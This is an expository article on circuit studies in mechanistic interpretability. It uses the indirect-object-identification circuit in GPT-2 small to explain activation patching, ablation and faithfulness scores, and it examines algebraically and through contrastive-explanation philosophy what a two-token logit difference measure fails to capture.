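# What circuit explanations scoped to chosen output tokens leave unexplained

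## How a circuit study works, shown on one task

In neural network research, a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a particular behaviour. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a trained network's internal parts to work out which algorithms it runs. A language model does too many things to explain at once, so researchers pick one behaviour, collect prompts that bring it out, and choose a numerical measure of how strongly the model shows it. In most studies, they calculate this measure from the scores of two or a few output tokens chosen in advance.

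The standard example uses GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object of the last clause, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The count is 26 in the 2022 preprint but 28 in the abstract of the 2023 ICLR version. The heads and scores here come from the preprint.

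### The parts of the model

GPT-2 reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. Its only output is a prediction of the next token.

The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, a running total at each position that every later component reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads are the only components that carry information between positions. At each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. It gives most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query and adds a transformed mixture of what it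 reads there to the stream at its own position. An MLP is a small network with one hidden layer that transforms the contents of the stream at each position separately.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final position's stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over the whole vocabulary. Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can also multiply a single head's output by the unembedding matrix to see, apart from the rescaling, how much that head alone adds to the logit of "Mary" or "John". They label each head by its layer number and then its head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

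### From prompts to a measure

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that several circuit studies share. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure. They decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and MLPs or into single neurons. Then they intervene on the parts one after another and discard those the measure does not depend on.

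For IOI, Wang and colleagues generated prompts from fifteen sentence templates, filling in first names from a list of 100 and places and objects from short lists of common words. Every inserted word was a single token. Each template had two versions, with the indirect object named first or second, so a model could not succeed just by repeating whichever name came first. The subject ("John") always appeared twice and the indirect object once.

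The candidate tokens were the two names. The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues also recorded the probability of the right name, which averaged 49%, but they used the logit difference to search for components.

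### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the output of one component with its saved value. If the model's output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. A sweep repeats this for every component of interest.

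The comparison prompt is the altered prompt that supplies the replacement values, which many papers call the corrupted prompt. Patching works in both directions. Putting comparison values into the normal run shows which components the behaviour needs, and putting normal values into the comparison run shows which components are enough to restore it. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, replacing one head's values in the normal run changes nothing because the other head is still enough, but restoring either one in the comparison run brings the behaviour back. If the job takes both heads, replacing either one's values breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

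Patching can find only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping values between these runs exposes the components that distinguish the two people. It misses the components that make the model answer with a country at all, because their values are much the same in both runs. The choice of comparison prompt matters just as much in the IOI task. A prompt in which Mary gives the drink to John tests for the identity and position of the indirect object. A prompt with an unrelated third name as the giver tests whether it matters that a name occurs twice.

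Ablation removes a component's information, and it comes in several types:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation substitutes its output on some other prompt, which makes it the same operation as patching comparison values into the normal run.

Some earlier work damaged a run by adding random noise to the token vectors instead. Heimersheim and Nanda report that few researchers still do this, partly because the model sometimes recovers the right answer despite the noise.

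Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on an earlier one's usual output as a kind of constant. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave". These prompts have the same grammar but no single right answer, and the averages came from prompts built on the same template. The average therefore still carries the information that a head was passing on a name, but not which name. Whatever leads GPT-2 to expect a person after "gave a drink to" thus partly survives the ablation, so a circuit tested this way does not have to produce all of that expectation itself.

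Changing one head's output also changes every head that reads from it, so a large effect on the logits may come through several routes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one route. The method replaces the head's output with its output on the comparison prompt, freezes all other heads at their original values, and passes the change to one chosen target, such as the final residual stream or the query of a later head.

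Searching by hand is slow. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step of the workflow with an algorithm called ACDC. It works from the output back towards the input, replacing the value on each connection with the comparison value and deleting the connection if the measure changes by less than a set threshold. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the separate effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once.

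### The IOI circuit

A short algorithm solves the task by finding the names in the sentence, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit's heads carry out these steps. They found the heads in reverse order, starting from the logits.

Using path patching from each head directly to the logits, the researchers found three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference. At the last position, these "name mover heads" attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and they copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers fed names directly through each head's output matrices. The input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

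Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had the opposite effect. Replacing either one raised the logit difference, which means that these heads normally lower it. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, so they are called negative name mover heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its training loss when its guess is wrong.

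Without four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject), the name movers would copy "John" as readily as "Mary". From the last position, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". Their output carries one signal for the name to avoid and another for the position where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from prompts where one or both signals were wrong. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*, where each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when random. The position signal therefore has more than twice the weight of the name signal, a difference the three-step algorithm leaves out.

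The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repeated name. Three duplicate token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less distinctly, 0.10) attend from the second "John" back to the first. Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) detect the repetition indirectly. Two previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) first copy "John" onto the token after its first occurrence, and the induction heads then attend from the second "John" to that token.

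Wang and colleagues found the last class of heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and even the negative head 10.7 had begun to help. The researchers added the eight strongest replacements to the circuit as backup name mover heads, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. They suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity, but they did not establish the cause.

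### Testing the circuit alone

The final step is to mean-ablate every attention head outside the circuit and measure the logit difference again. Faithfulness is how close the result is to the full model's. The 26 heads in the circuit produced a logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so Wang and colleagues credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. All twelve MLPs kept running in this test, and they matter a good deal. With every MLP after the first layer ablated, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, which favours the wrong name.

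Two stricter tests gave mixed results. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. Removing heads at random, or a whole class at a time, had similar effects on the two. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. To test minimality, they checked whether the circuit needed every head, and found that each one could shift the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. They also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads. Its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, but random removals more easily showed that it was incomplete.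 A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains all the right parts.

A successful prediction gave better support for the mechanism. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rank the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

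Later studies mostly report a normalised score:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (model score − fully ablated score)

A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the chosen measure, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) ablate each connection outside the circuit by replacing its value with the one it has on the comparison prompt, so the fully ablated score is the full model's score on that prompt.

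The baseline can change the result noticeably. The 87% for the IOI circuit is a plain ratio, which equals the normalised score only if the fully ablated model scores zero. If the comparison prompts instead swap the roles of the two names and the model prefers the other name just as strongly, the baseline is −3.56. A circuit score of 3.10 then gives (3.10 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56), or about 0.94. The normalised score can also exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out heads that lower the score can outscore the full model. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier findings that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods. For that reason, their software library, CircuitKIT, reports several checks side by side.

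### Candidate tokens in other studies

Other well-known studies follow the same plan with different candidate tokens. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had GPT-2 small continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and similar openings. For this opening, they took the total probability of two-digit endings above 32 and subtracted the total for those at or below 32. The model scored 81.7% on this measure and their circuit scored 72.7%. Unlike the IOI circuit, this one includes MLPs, and the last four of them account for most of the increase in the probabilities of later years.

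In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a small model predicts the next function argument to list in code documentation. They measured the logit of the correct argument name minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. They say they do not study how the model predicts that the next token is a variable name at all, and they chose both the measure and the comparison prompts to exclude that question.

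Conmy and colleagues describe work by Mathwin and colleagues on gendered pronouns, with prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". Ferrando and Costa-jussà (*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, 2024) studied subject-verb agreement by comparing two forms of one verb in Google's Gemma 2B, while Wu and colleagues study it by comparing all singular verbs in a set with all plural ones.

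| Task | Candidate tokens | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The two names, e.g. "Mary" and "John" | Logit difference | Wang and colleagues |
| Greater-than | Two-digit years | Probability of later years minus probability of the rest | Hanna and colleagues |
| Python docstrings | The correct argument name and the highest-scoring wrong one | Logit difference | Heimersheim and Janiak |
| Gendered pronouns | The right pronoun, e.g. "he", and an incorrect alternative | Variant of logit difference | Conmy and colleagues |
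| Subject-verb agreement | Two verb forms, e.g. "has" and "have" | Logit difference | Ferrando and Costa-jussà |
| Subject-verb agreement | Sets of singular and plural verbs | Difference in summed probabilities or logits | Wu and colleagues |

The logit difference was still a common default in 2026, even in papers on different questions. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applies it to the IOI task in six models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how models appear to repair themselves after damage, uses the published IOI circuit as a test case and scores it by the logit difference between the two names. The IOI experiments in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) use the same metric.

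*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) counts an answer as correct if the right name's logit exceeds the other name's, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Its experiments swap heads between two runs and measure how far the logit difference moves towards the other run's answer. None of GPT-2 small's 144 heads moves it more than 7.3% of the way alone, but a set of three moves it at least 90%, which is enough to redirect the choice between the two names. By comparison, Wang and colleagues list 26 heads as taking part in that choice.

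*Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the gap in logit difference between the normal and comparison prompts the "canonical" statistic of IOI-style analysis. It also applies the measure to answers several tokens long, such as long country names, by scoring only the first token of each.

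## What a logit difference keeps and what it cancels

The logit difference compares two of the roughly 50,000 scores that GPT-2 small produces for the next token. Some changes to the model's output leave this difference unchanged, and simple algebra shows which ones. This matters for any faithfulness score, because a circuit can match the model's logit difference perfectly and still predict quite different words.

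### One direction among 768

Let x be the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. With LN for the final rescaling step, called layer norm, and W_U for the unembedding matrix, the vector of logits z is

z = W_U · LN(x)

The logit of "Mary" is the dot product of LN(x) with w(Mary), the unembedding vector for that token. Subtracting the logit of "John" gives

z(Mary) − z(John) = [w(Mary) − w(John)] · LN(x)

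The vector in brackets is the same for every prompt, so the logit difference depends only on the position of LN(x) along a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. Moving LN(x) in any of the 767 dimensions at right angles to that direction doesn't change the logit difference.

The differences among *n* candidate tokens span at most *n* − 1 directions, because the differences between the first candidate and each of the others determine every other comparison. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) studies the same geometry in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". To save storage, developers often keep only the teacher's most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. These rescaled probabilities determine the teacher's whole output only if the number of tokens kept exceeds the width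 of the residual stream. Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed that they could recover the full output from that point on in seven open models, with widths from 2,048 to 8,192. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so it would take 769 tokens, and the IOI measure uses two.

Because the residual stream is a sum and the logit difference corresponds to a single direction in it, each head and each MLP adds its own contribution to the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this makes the logit difference a natural unit for transformers. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 raises the difference by 1, whatever the other components do. By contrast, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

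### A ratio of two probabilities

If Z is the sum that softmax divides by, then ln P(v) = z(v) − ln Z for any token v. Since ln Z is the same for every token, it drops out of the subtraction:

z(Mary) − z(John) = ln P(Mary) − ln P(John) = ln [P(Mary) / P(John)]

*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use, runs GPT-2 small on an IOI prompt in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The model gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and "John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logit difference is 2.74, and e^2.74 is about 15.5, which matches the ratio of the two probabilities apart from rounding.

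The other tokens affect the probabilities of the names only through Z, so once ln Z cancels, they have no influence left. Two kinds of change then have no effect on the logit difference:

- an equal change to the logits of both names
- any change at all to the logits of other tokens

In the tutorial's example, "the" has a probability of 4.67%, slightly more than "John". Adding 5 to the logit of "the" would make it the model's top prediction at about 88% and lower "Mary" to 9%, but the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would still be 2.74.

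The difference also doesn't show which of the two logits moved. Adding 1 to the logit of "Mary" in this example raises the difference to 3.74 and the probability of "Mary" to 86%. Subtracting 1 from the logit of "John" instead also gives 3.74, but raises the probability of "Mary" to only 72%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can mislead researchers in patching experiments. The comparison run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its output lowers the wrong answer's logit and looks like a partial recovery. They advise checking the individual logits as well.

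Researchers mostly want the cancellation because it lets them study how the model chooses between two names without also explaining why it predicts a name at all. The drawback is that a circuit's score doesn't depend on whether the circuit reproduces that more general prediction.

### How the final layer norm complicates this

The algebra so far treats LN(x) as given, but components write to x, before the final layer norm. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda breaks layer norm into four steps. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds a learned bias to each. Only the division is non-linear. With the learned weights folded into a vector u, the logit difference becomes

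z(Mary) − z(John) = u · (x − mean) / σ + constant

The constant comes from the learned bias and depends only on the two tokens. In GPT-2 small, it adds about 1 logit to "John" relative to "Mary" on every prompt. The TransformerLens tutorial links this to "John" being the more frequent token. It uses each prompt twice, with each name as the right answer once, so that the constants cancel in the average.

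The division by σ is harder to remove, because σ depends on everything in the residual stream. A component can write at right angles to u and still change the logit difference by making the stream larger. If σ rises by 10% and nothing else changes, the part of the difference that comes from the stream shrinks by about 9%. Wu, Gurnee and colleagues describe "entropy neurons", which work mainly this way. They write to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, and so scale down all the logits together. The two invariances are therefore exact for changes in the logits, but only approximate for what a component adds to the stream.

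Researchers hold σ at the value it had in the run they are analysing, so the contributions of all the components add up exactly to the logit difference. The tutorial checks this on eight prompts and gets an average difference of 3.552 both from the logits and from the projection of the stream. This decomposition is accurate for the run being analysed, but it doesn't predict the result of an ablation, which changes σ and may also change what later components do. Wang and colleagues left out the final layer norm when they compared how strongly heads attended to a name with how strongly the heads wrote in its direction. They report that ways of including it were complicated and gave similar correlations.

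### Whether a name comes next, and which one

The probability of "Mary" has two parts: the chance that the next token is one of the two candidates, and the chance that it is "Mary" if so. In logarithms the two parts add:

ln P(Mary) = ln P(Mary or John) + ln P(Mary, given Mary or John)

The logit difference determines how probability is split between the two names. If the difference is Δ, "Mary" gets a share of 1 / (1 + e^−Δ) of their joint probability. The difference doesn't limit the joint probability itself, which could be 99% or 0.001% with the same Δ.

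Wang and colleagues report an average logit difference of 3.56 on the IOI task and an average probability of 49% for the right name. In a hypothetical prompt with exactly these values, "Mary" has 49% and "John", which is about 35 times less probable, has 1.4%. Together the two names have 50.4%, which leaves 49.6% for all other tokens.

On this prompt, ln P(Mary) is −0.713. Of this, −0.685 comes from the chance that either name appears, and only −0.028 from the choice between them. So about 96% of the model's uncertainty about "Mary", measured this way, comes from a part of the prediction that the logit difference leaves out.

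The two names' joint probability, which the logit difference doesn't measure, also seems to vary across real prompts. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the subject ("John") again, the mean logit difference hardly moved, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the mean probability of the right name rose from 49% to 59%. On a single prompt with these values, the names' joint probability would have risen from about 50% to 61%. Means over a whole dataset can't prove that this happened, but the right name was already so strongly favored over the other that a further shift between them could have added little to its probability.

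### Splitting the KL divergence

To compare a circuit with the model over the whole vocabulary, researchers can use the KL divergence. If P holds the full model's probabilities and Q the circuit's, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln [P(v) / Q(v)], summed over every token v

Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. *A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017) describes it as the waste from encoding one language with a system built for another. The order of P and Q matters because the model's own probabilities determine each token's weight.

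Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define a patching score as the KL divergence between the normal run and the comparison run, minus the divergence that remains after the patch. A patch scores well if it brings the entire output back towards normal. Their logit difference score instead divides the patch's change to the logit difference by the gap between the two runs. This puts different tasks on a common scale, usually from 0 to 1, but other tokens still have no effect on the score.

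The KL divergence splits along the same line as ln P(Mary). Let *m* be the total probability of the candidates in the full model and *n* their total in the circuit. For each candidate v, P(v) equals *m* times its probability within the candidate set, and Q(v) equals *n* times the matching figure for the circuit. The logarithm of the ratio P(v)/Q(v) then separates into ln(*m*/*n*) and a part that concerns only the candidates' relative probabilities. The same step works for all other tokens with 1 − *m* and 1 − *n*. Adding everything up gives

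D(P ‖ Q) = D[(*m*, 1 − *m*) ‖ (*n*, 1 − *n*)] + *m* × D(within the candidates) + (1 − *m*) × D(among the rest)

This is an identity, with no approximation in it. Each piece answers a plain question about the circuit:

- The mass term compares how much probability the model and the circuit give to the candidates as a group.
- The choice term compares how they divide that probability between the candidates.
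- The remainder term compares how they spread probability over all the other tokens.

A two-token logit difference affects only the choice term. If the circuit and the model have the same difference on a prompt, the choice term is zero for that prompt, but the mass and remainder terms can be any size.

Leinster calls the general form of this identity the chain rule. He proves that, up to a constant factor, KL divergence is the only measure that satisfies the chain rule and three basic conditions: the measure is zero for identical distributions, doesn't depend on the order in which the outcomes are listed, and meets a mild regularity requirement.

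Distillation researchers use the same split. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) applies it to image classifiers and other models, separating a single target class from all the others. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) applies it to a language model's most probable tokens, separating the total probability on that set from how that probability is distributed within the set. *RELAY* (2026) notes that a student can match its teacher perfectly within the set and still have a positive KL divergence over the full vocabulary.

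Khanbayov and Kurban measured what happens when training controls only the choice term. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to match the relative probabilities of the 256 tokens that Llama-3.1-8B ranked highest. The teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside this set. The student ended at 7.8% and was still moving away from the teacher, while a student that learned from the full vocabulary ended at 4.7%. Adding the usual objective of predicting the actual next token shrank the gap between the two students about fourfold but didn't close it. A circuit search doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't drift this way. But if the search scores circuits only by logit difference, the score doesn't favour keeping a component whose only effect is to make names more likely than other words.

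### A worked example

Return to the hypothetical prompt with a logit difference of 3.56 and "Mary" at 49%. Suppose a circuit lowers the logits of both names by 2.95 and leaves every other logit alone. The difference is still 3.56, so the circuit's faithfulness is a perfect 100%. The joint probability of the names, however, falls from 50.4% to 5.0%. The choice and remainder terms are both zero, because the relative probabilities within each group haven't changed, and the mass term is

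0.504 × ln(0.504 / 0.050) + 0.496 × ln(0.496 / 0.950) ≈ 1.16 − 0.32 = 0.84 nats

If the next tokens followed the model's distribution, the circuit would typically assign them a little over 40% of the probability the model does. The divergence would be 0.50 nats if it were weighted by the circuit's probabilities instead of the model's, so a study that reports KL divergence has to state the order of the two distributions.

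Two other hypothetical circuits help show how large 0.84 is. Both keep the joint probability of the names at 50.4% and change only how it is split between them.

| Output on the hypothetical prompt | Logit difference | "Mary" | "John" | Other tokens | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.56 | 49.0% | 1.4% | 49.6% | 0 |
| Both names' logits lowered by 2.95 | 3.56 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 95.0% | 0.84 |
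| Choice between names slightly weaker | 3.10 | 48.2% | 2.2% | 49.6% | 0.002 |
| Names equally likely | 0 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 49.6% | 0.29 |

A circuit that cannot tell the names apart scores zero on the logit difference, yet its output is much closer to the model's than that of the circuit with the perfect score. The row with a difference of 3.10 matches the average score of the published IOI circuit. If a shortfall of this size were the only error, it would add only 0.002 nats of KL divergence, because the probability of "Mary" within the pair is already so near 100% that half a logit barely changes the output. Small changes in how strongly a circuit prefers one name are therefore hard to detect with KL divergence but easy to detect with the logit difference.

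The example exaggerates how independently logits can change. GPT-2 small computes all its logits from the same 768 numbers, so a component generally can't lower two logits and leave the other 50,000 unchanged. Lowering "Mary" and "John" would probably lower other first names too. The 0.84 nats figure is also not an estimate for the published circuit, which Wang and colleagues tested with all MLPs running and with average values that still carried some information about names.

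### Why averages need care

The hypothetical prompt treated averages as values for a single sentence, which is fine for an illustration but wrong for the dataset. TransformerLens and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) both convert an average logit difference of about 3.5 into a probability ratio of about 33. This is the geometric mean of the ratios, and the ordinary mean can be much larger.

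Converting an average logit difference to a probability ratio does not give the average ratio, as the eight prompts in the TransformerLens tutorial show. Their logit differences run from 1.72 to 5.77, so the right name is between 6 and 320 times as probable as the wrong one. The average difference of 3.552 corresponds to a ratio of 35, but the eight ratios average 81. The wrong name's share of the two names' combined probability averages 4.8%, compared with 2.8% when calculated from the average difference. For the same reason, 1.4% is not the mean probability of the wrong name over the 100,000 IOI prompts, and 49.6% is not the mean outside probability.

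Another published IOI result is that "Mary" had a higher logit than "John" on 99.3% of prompts. This percentage counts a small lead the same as a large one. "Mary" may also have been the model's top prediction less often than that, because another word could have had a higher logit than both names.

Averaging also cancels errors across prompts. Faithfulness in the IOI study compares the model's average logit difference with the circuit's. Suppose the model's difference is 3.56 on every prompt, and a circuit's is 5.56 on half of them and 1.56 on the other half. The circuit is off by 2 on every prompt, but its faithfulness is perfect because the two averages match. Averaging the absolute error on each prompt would reveal this, but it still wouldn't measure errors in the logits of other tokens.

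### Measures with more than two candidates

Researchers handle tasks with many wrong answers in several ways. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms. They subtracted the highest logit among the 25 incorrect capital letters from the logit of the correct one. Heimersheim and Janiak used the same kind of measure for Python argument names.

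A positive score here means that the correct answer beats every alternative in the set, which a comparison with one fixed alternative can't guarantee. But the strongest alternative can change from prompt to prompt, or when a researcher ablates a head, and the score then depends on a different direction in the residual stream. The score also doesn't determine the correct answer's share of the set's probability. With 26 letters and a score of 3.56, the correct letter could have 97% of that probability if only one alternative is at all likely, or as little as 58% if all 25 alternatives are tied.

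Other studies sum over whole classes of answers, and the result depends on which quantity they sum. The greater-than score of Hanna, Liu and Variengien is the difference between probabilities summed over two groups of two-digit years. It equals the total probability of all the years multiplied by the margin between the groups as a share of that total. Unlike a logit difference, it therefore falls when probability moves from the years to other tokens. The score is also a lower bound on the years' total probability. GPT-2 small scores 81.7%, so the years must have at least 81.7% of the probability on average, and the circuit's score of 72.7% implies at least 72.7% for the circuit.

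A study could instead take the logarithm of each class's total probability and subtract one from the other. Z then cancels, as it does for two names, so probability outside the classes has no effect. But the direction being measured now changes with the prompt, because the tokens in each class are weighted in proportion to their current probability. Moving probability from one correct answer to another doesn't change the score.

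One option that Wu, Tonin and Cevher use for singular and plural verbs is to add up the logits themselves. This keeps the measure linear, but it also gives a verb that the model would almost never choose as much influence as the most likely one. If the two classes differ in size, the measure needs to use the mean logit of each instead. With 12 singular verbs and 10 plural ones, adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary would raise the difference between the sums by 2 without changing the model's predictions.

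## Why researchers ask about one token rather than another

Researchers who use the logit difference know that it ignores most of the model's output, and many choose it for that reason. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, but they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

### The case for the logit difference

GPT-2 small does many things at once when it processes an IOI prompt. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda lists some that probably have separate circuits, such as recognising English, tracking how common each word is, copying any name already in the text, and predicting that a name should come next. The probability of "Mary" depends on all of these. Nanda argues these circuits should favour "Mary" and "John" equally, so subtracting one logit from the other cancels their effects and leaves the effect of the circuit that distinguishes the two names.

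Zhang and Nanda make the same argument with a hypothetical attention head that raises the logit of every name. They call this head important but say it "should not be viewed as part of the IOI circuit". A search that used the probability or the logit of "Mary" alone could pick it out, but one that used the logit difference would not.

Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels out a head's general boost to names only if the head raises both by the same amount. Running every prompt a second time with the names swapped removes a constant preference for one name, but not a preference that depends on a name's role in the sentence. Suppose a head copies names in proportion to how often they occur, adding 1 to the indirect object's logit, since that name occurs once, and 2 to the subject's, since that name occurs twice. The head makes both names more likely, but its score, the amount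 it adds to the indirect object's logit minus the amount it adds to the subject's, is −1 on every prompt, swapped or not.

As Zhang and Nanda note, the patch also has to change a head's output for the head to show up on any measure. If the comparison prompt is another IOI sentence with the two roles reversed, a head that boosts all names probably does much the same in both runs, so the choice of prompt already excludes it. The logit difference does more to exclude such heads when the comparison prompt changes more of the sentence.

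Finally, the argument depends on treating the IOI task as a choice between two names. If the task is instead to complete the sentence with "Mary", a head that raises the probability of names in general contributes to it. No experiment can settle whether such a head contributes to the task, because the answer depends on how researchers define the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda's second argument is that the logit difference is nearly linear, so researchers can add up the components' contributions to it as long as the scale of the final layer norm stays roughly constant. These contributions predict the effect of removing a component only if the other components behave as before, and backup heads don't. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this "Hydra effect" in which later components made up for about 70% of what an ablated one had contributed. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 1 to the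 logit difference would lower it by only 0.3. They think an effect of that size is usually still visible.

Linearity is a reason to prefer logits to probabilities, but it doesn't favour any particular pair of tokens. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "the" is just as linear as "Mary" minus "John", and so is "Mary" minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary. TransformerLens shifts the logits by default so that they average zero, which makes the logit of "Mary" alone equal to "Mary" minus the average.

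The remaining argument for the logit difference is that it shows partial effects. Accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another, so it can miss a component that contributes a little, and most behaviours come from many small contributions. This assumes that a small shift in the difference matters even if the model's top answer stays the same, which is reasonable in an exploratory search. But log probability and KL divergence also change continuously, and Zhang and Nanda accept KL divergence as a reasonable measure for finding circuits. Only the argument about controlling for other circuits gives a reason to compare "Mary" with "John" in particular.

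### Contrastive explanation in philosophy

According to the philosopher van Fraassen (1980), a why-question has the form "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives called the contrast class. The person asking often leaves X unstated, and changing X changes the answer. In an example from Khalifa, who defends this view of explanation, the question of why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry has a very different answer from the question of why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology.

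Peter Lipton worked out that a causal answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude. If Johnson runs unusually well in thin air and Christie doesn't, the altitude can explain why Johnson won rather than Christie. But if Williams also runs unusually well in thin air, the altitude can't explain why Johnson won rather than Williams, even though it helped Johnson win. Similarly, Zhang and Nanda's name-boosting head is a cause of the model's predicting "Mary", but it doesn't help to explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

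Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the full form of an explanation that contrasts both effect and cause as "E happened rather than E′ because of C rather than C′." A patching experiment supplies both contrasts. E and E′ are the two candidate tokens, and C and C′ are a component's values on the normal prompt and on the comparison prompt. A result for name mover head 9.9 would read "the model prefers 'Mary' to 'John' because head 9.9 has its normal output rather than its output on the comparison prompt."

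Whether such an answer also explains P itself depends on what "rather than" means. On one view, "P rather than Q" is equivalent to "P and not Q", so an explanation of why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John" would have to explain why it predicted "Mary". Lipton rejected this equivalence. The logit difference fits his view better, because a circuit can match the model's logit difference between the two names while giving both of them very low probabilities.

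Researchers could compare "Mary" with tokens other than "John". On the milk-bottle prompt in the TransformerLens tutorial, the logit of "Mary" is 2.71 above that of "the", 2.74 above "John", 2.84 above "them" and 3.25 above "his". These margins are similar in size, but different parts of the model may produce them.

### Contrastive explanations of language models

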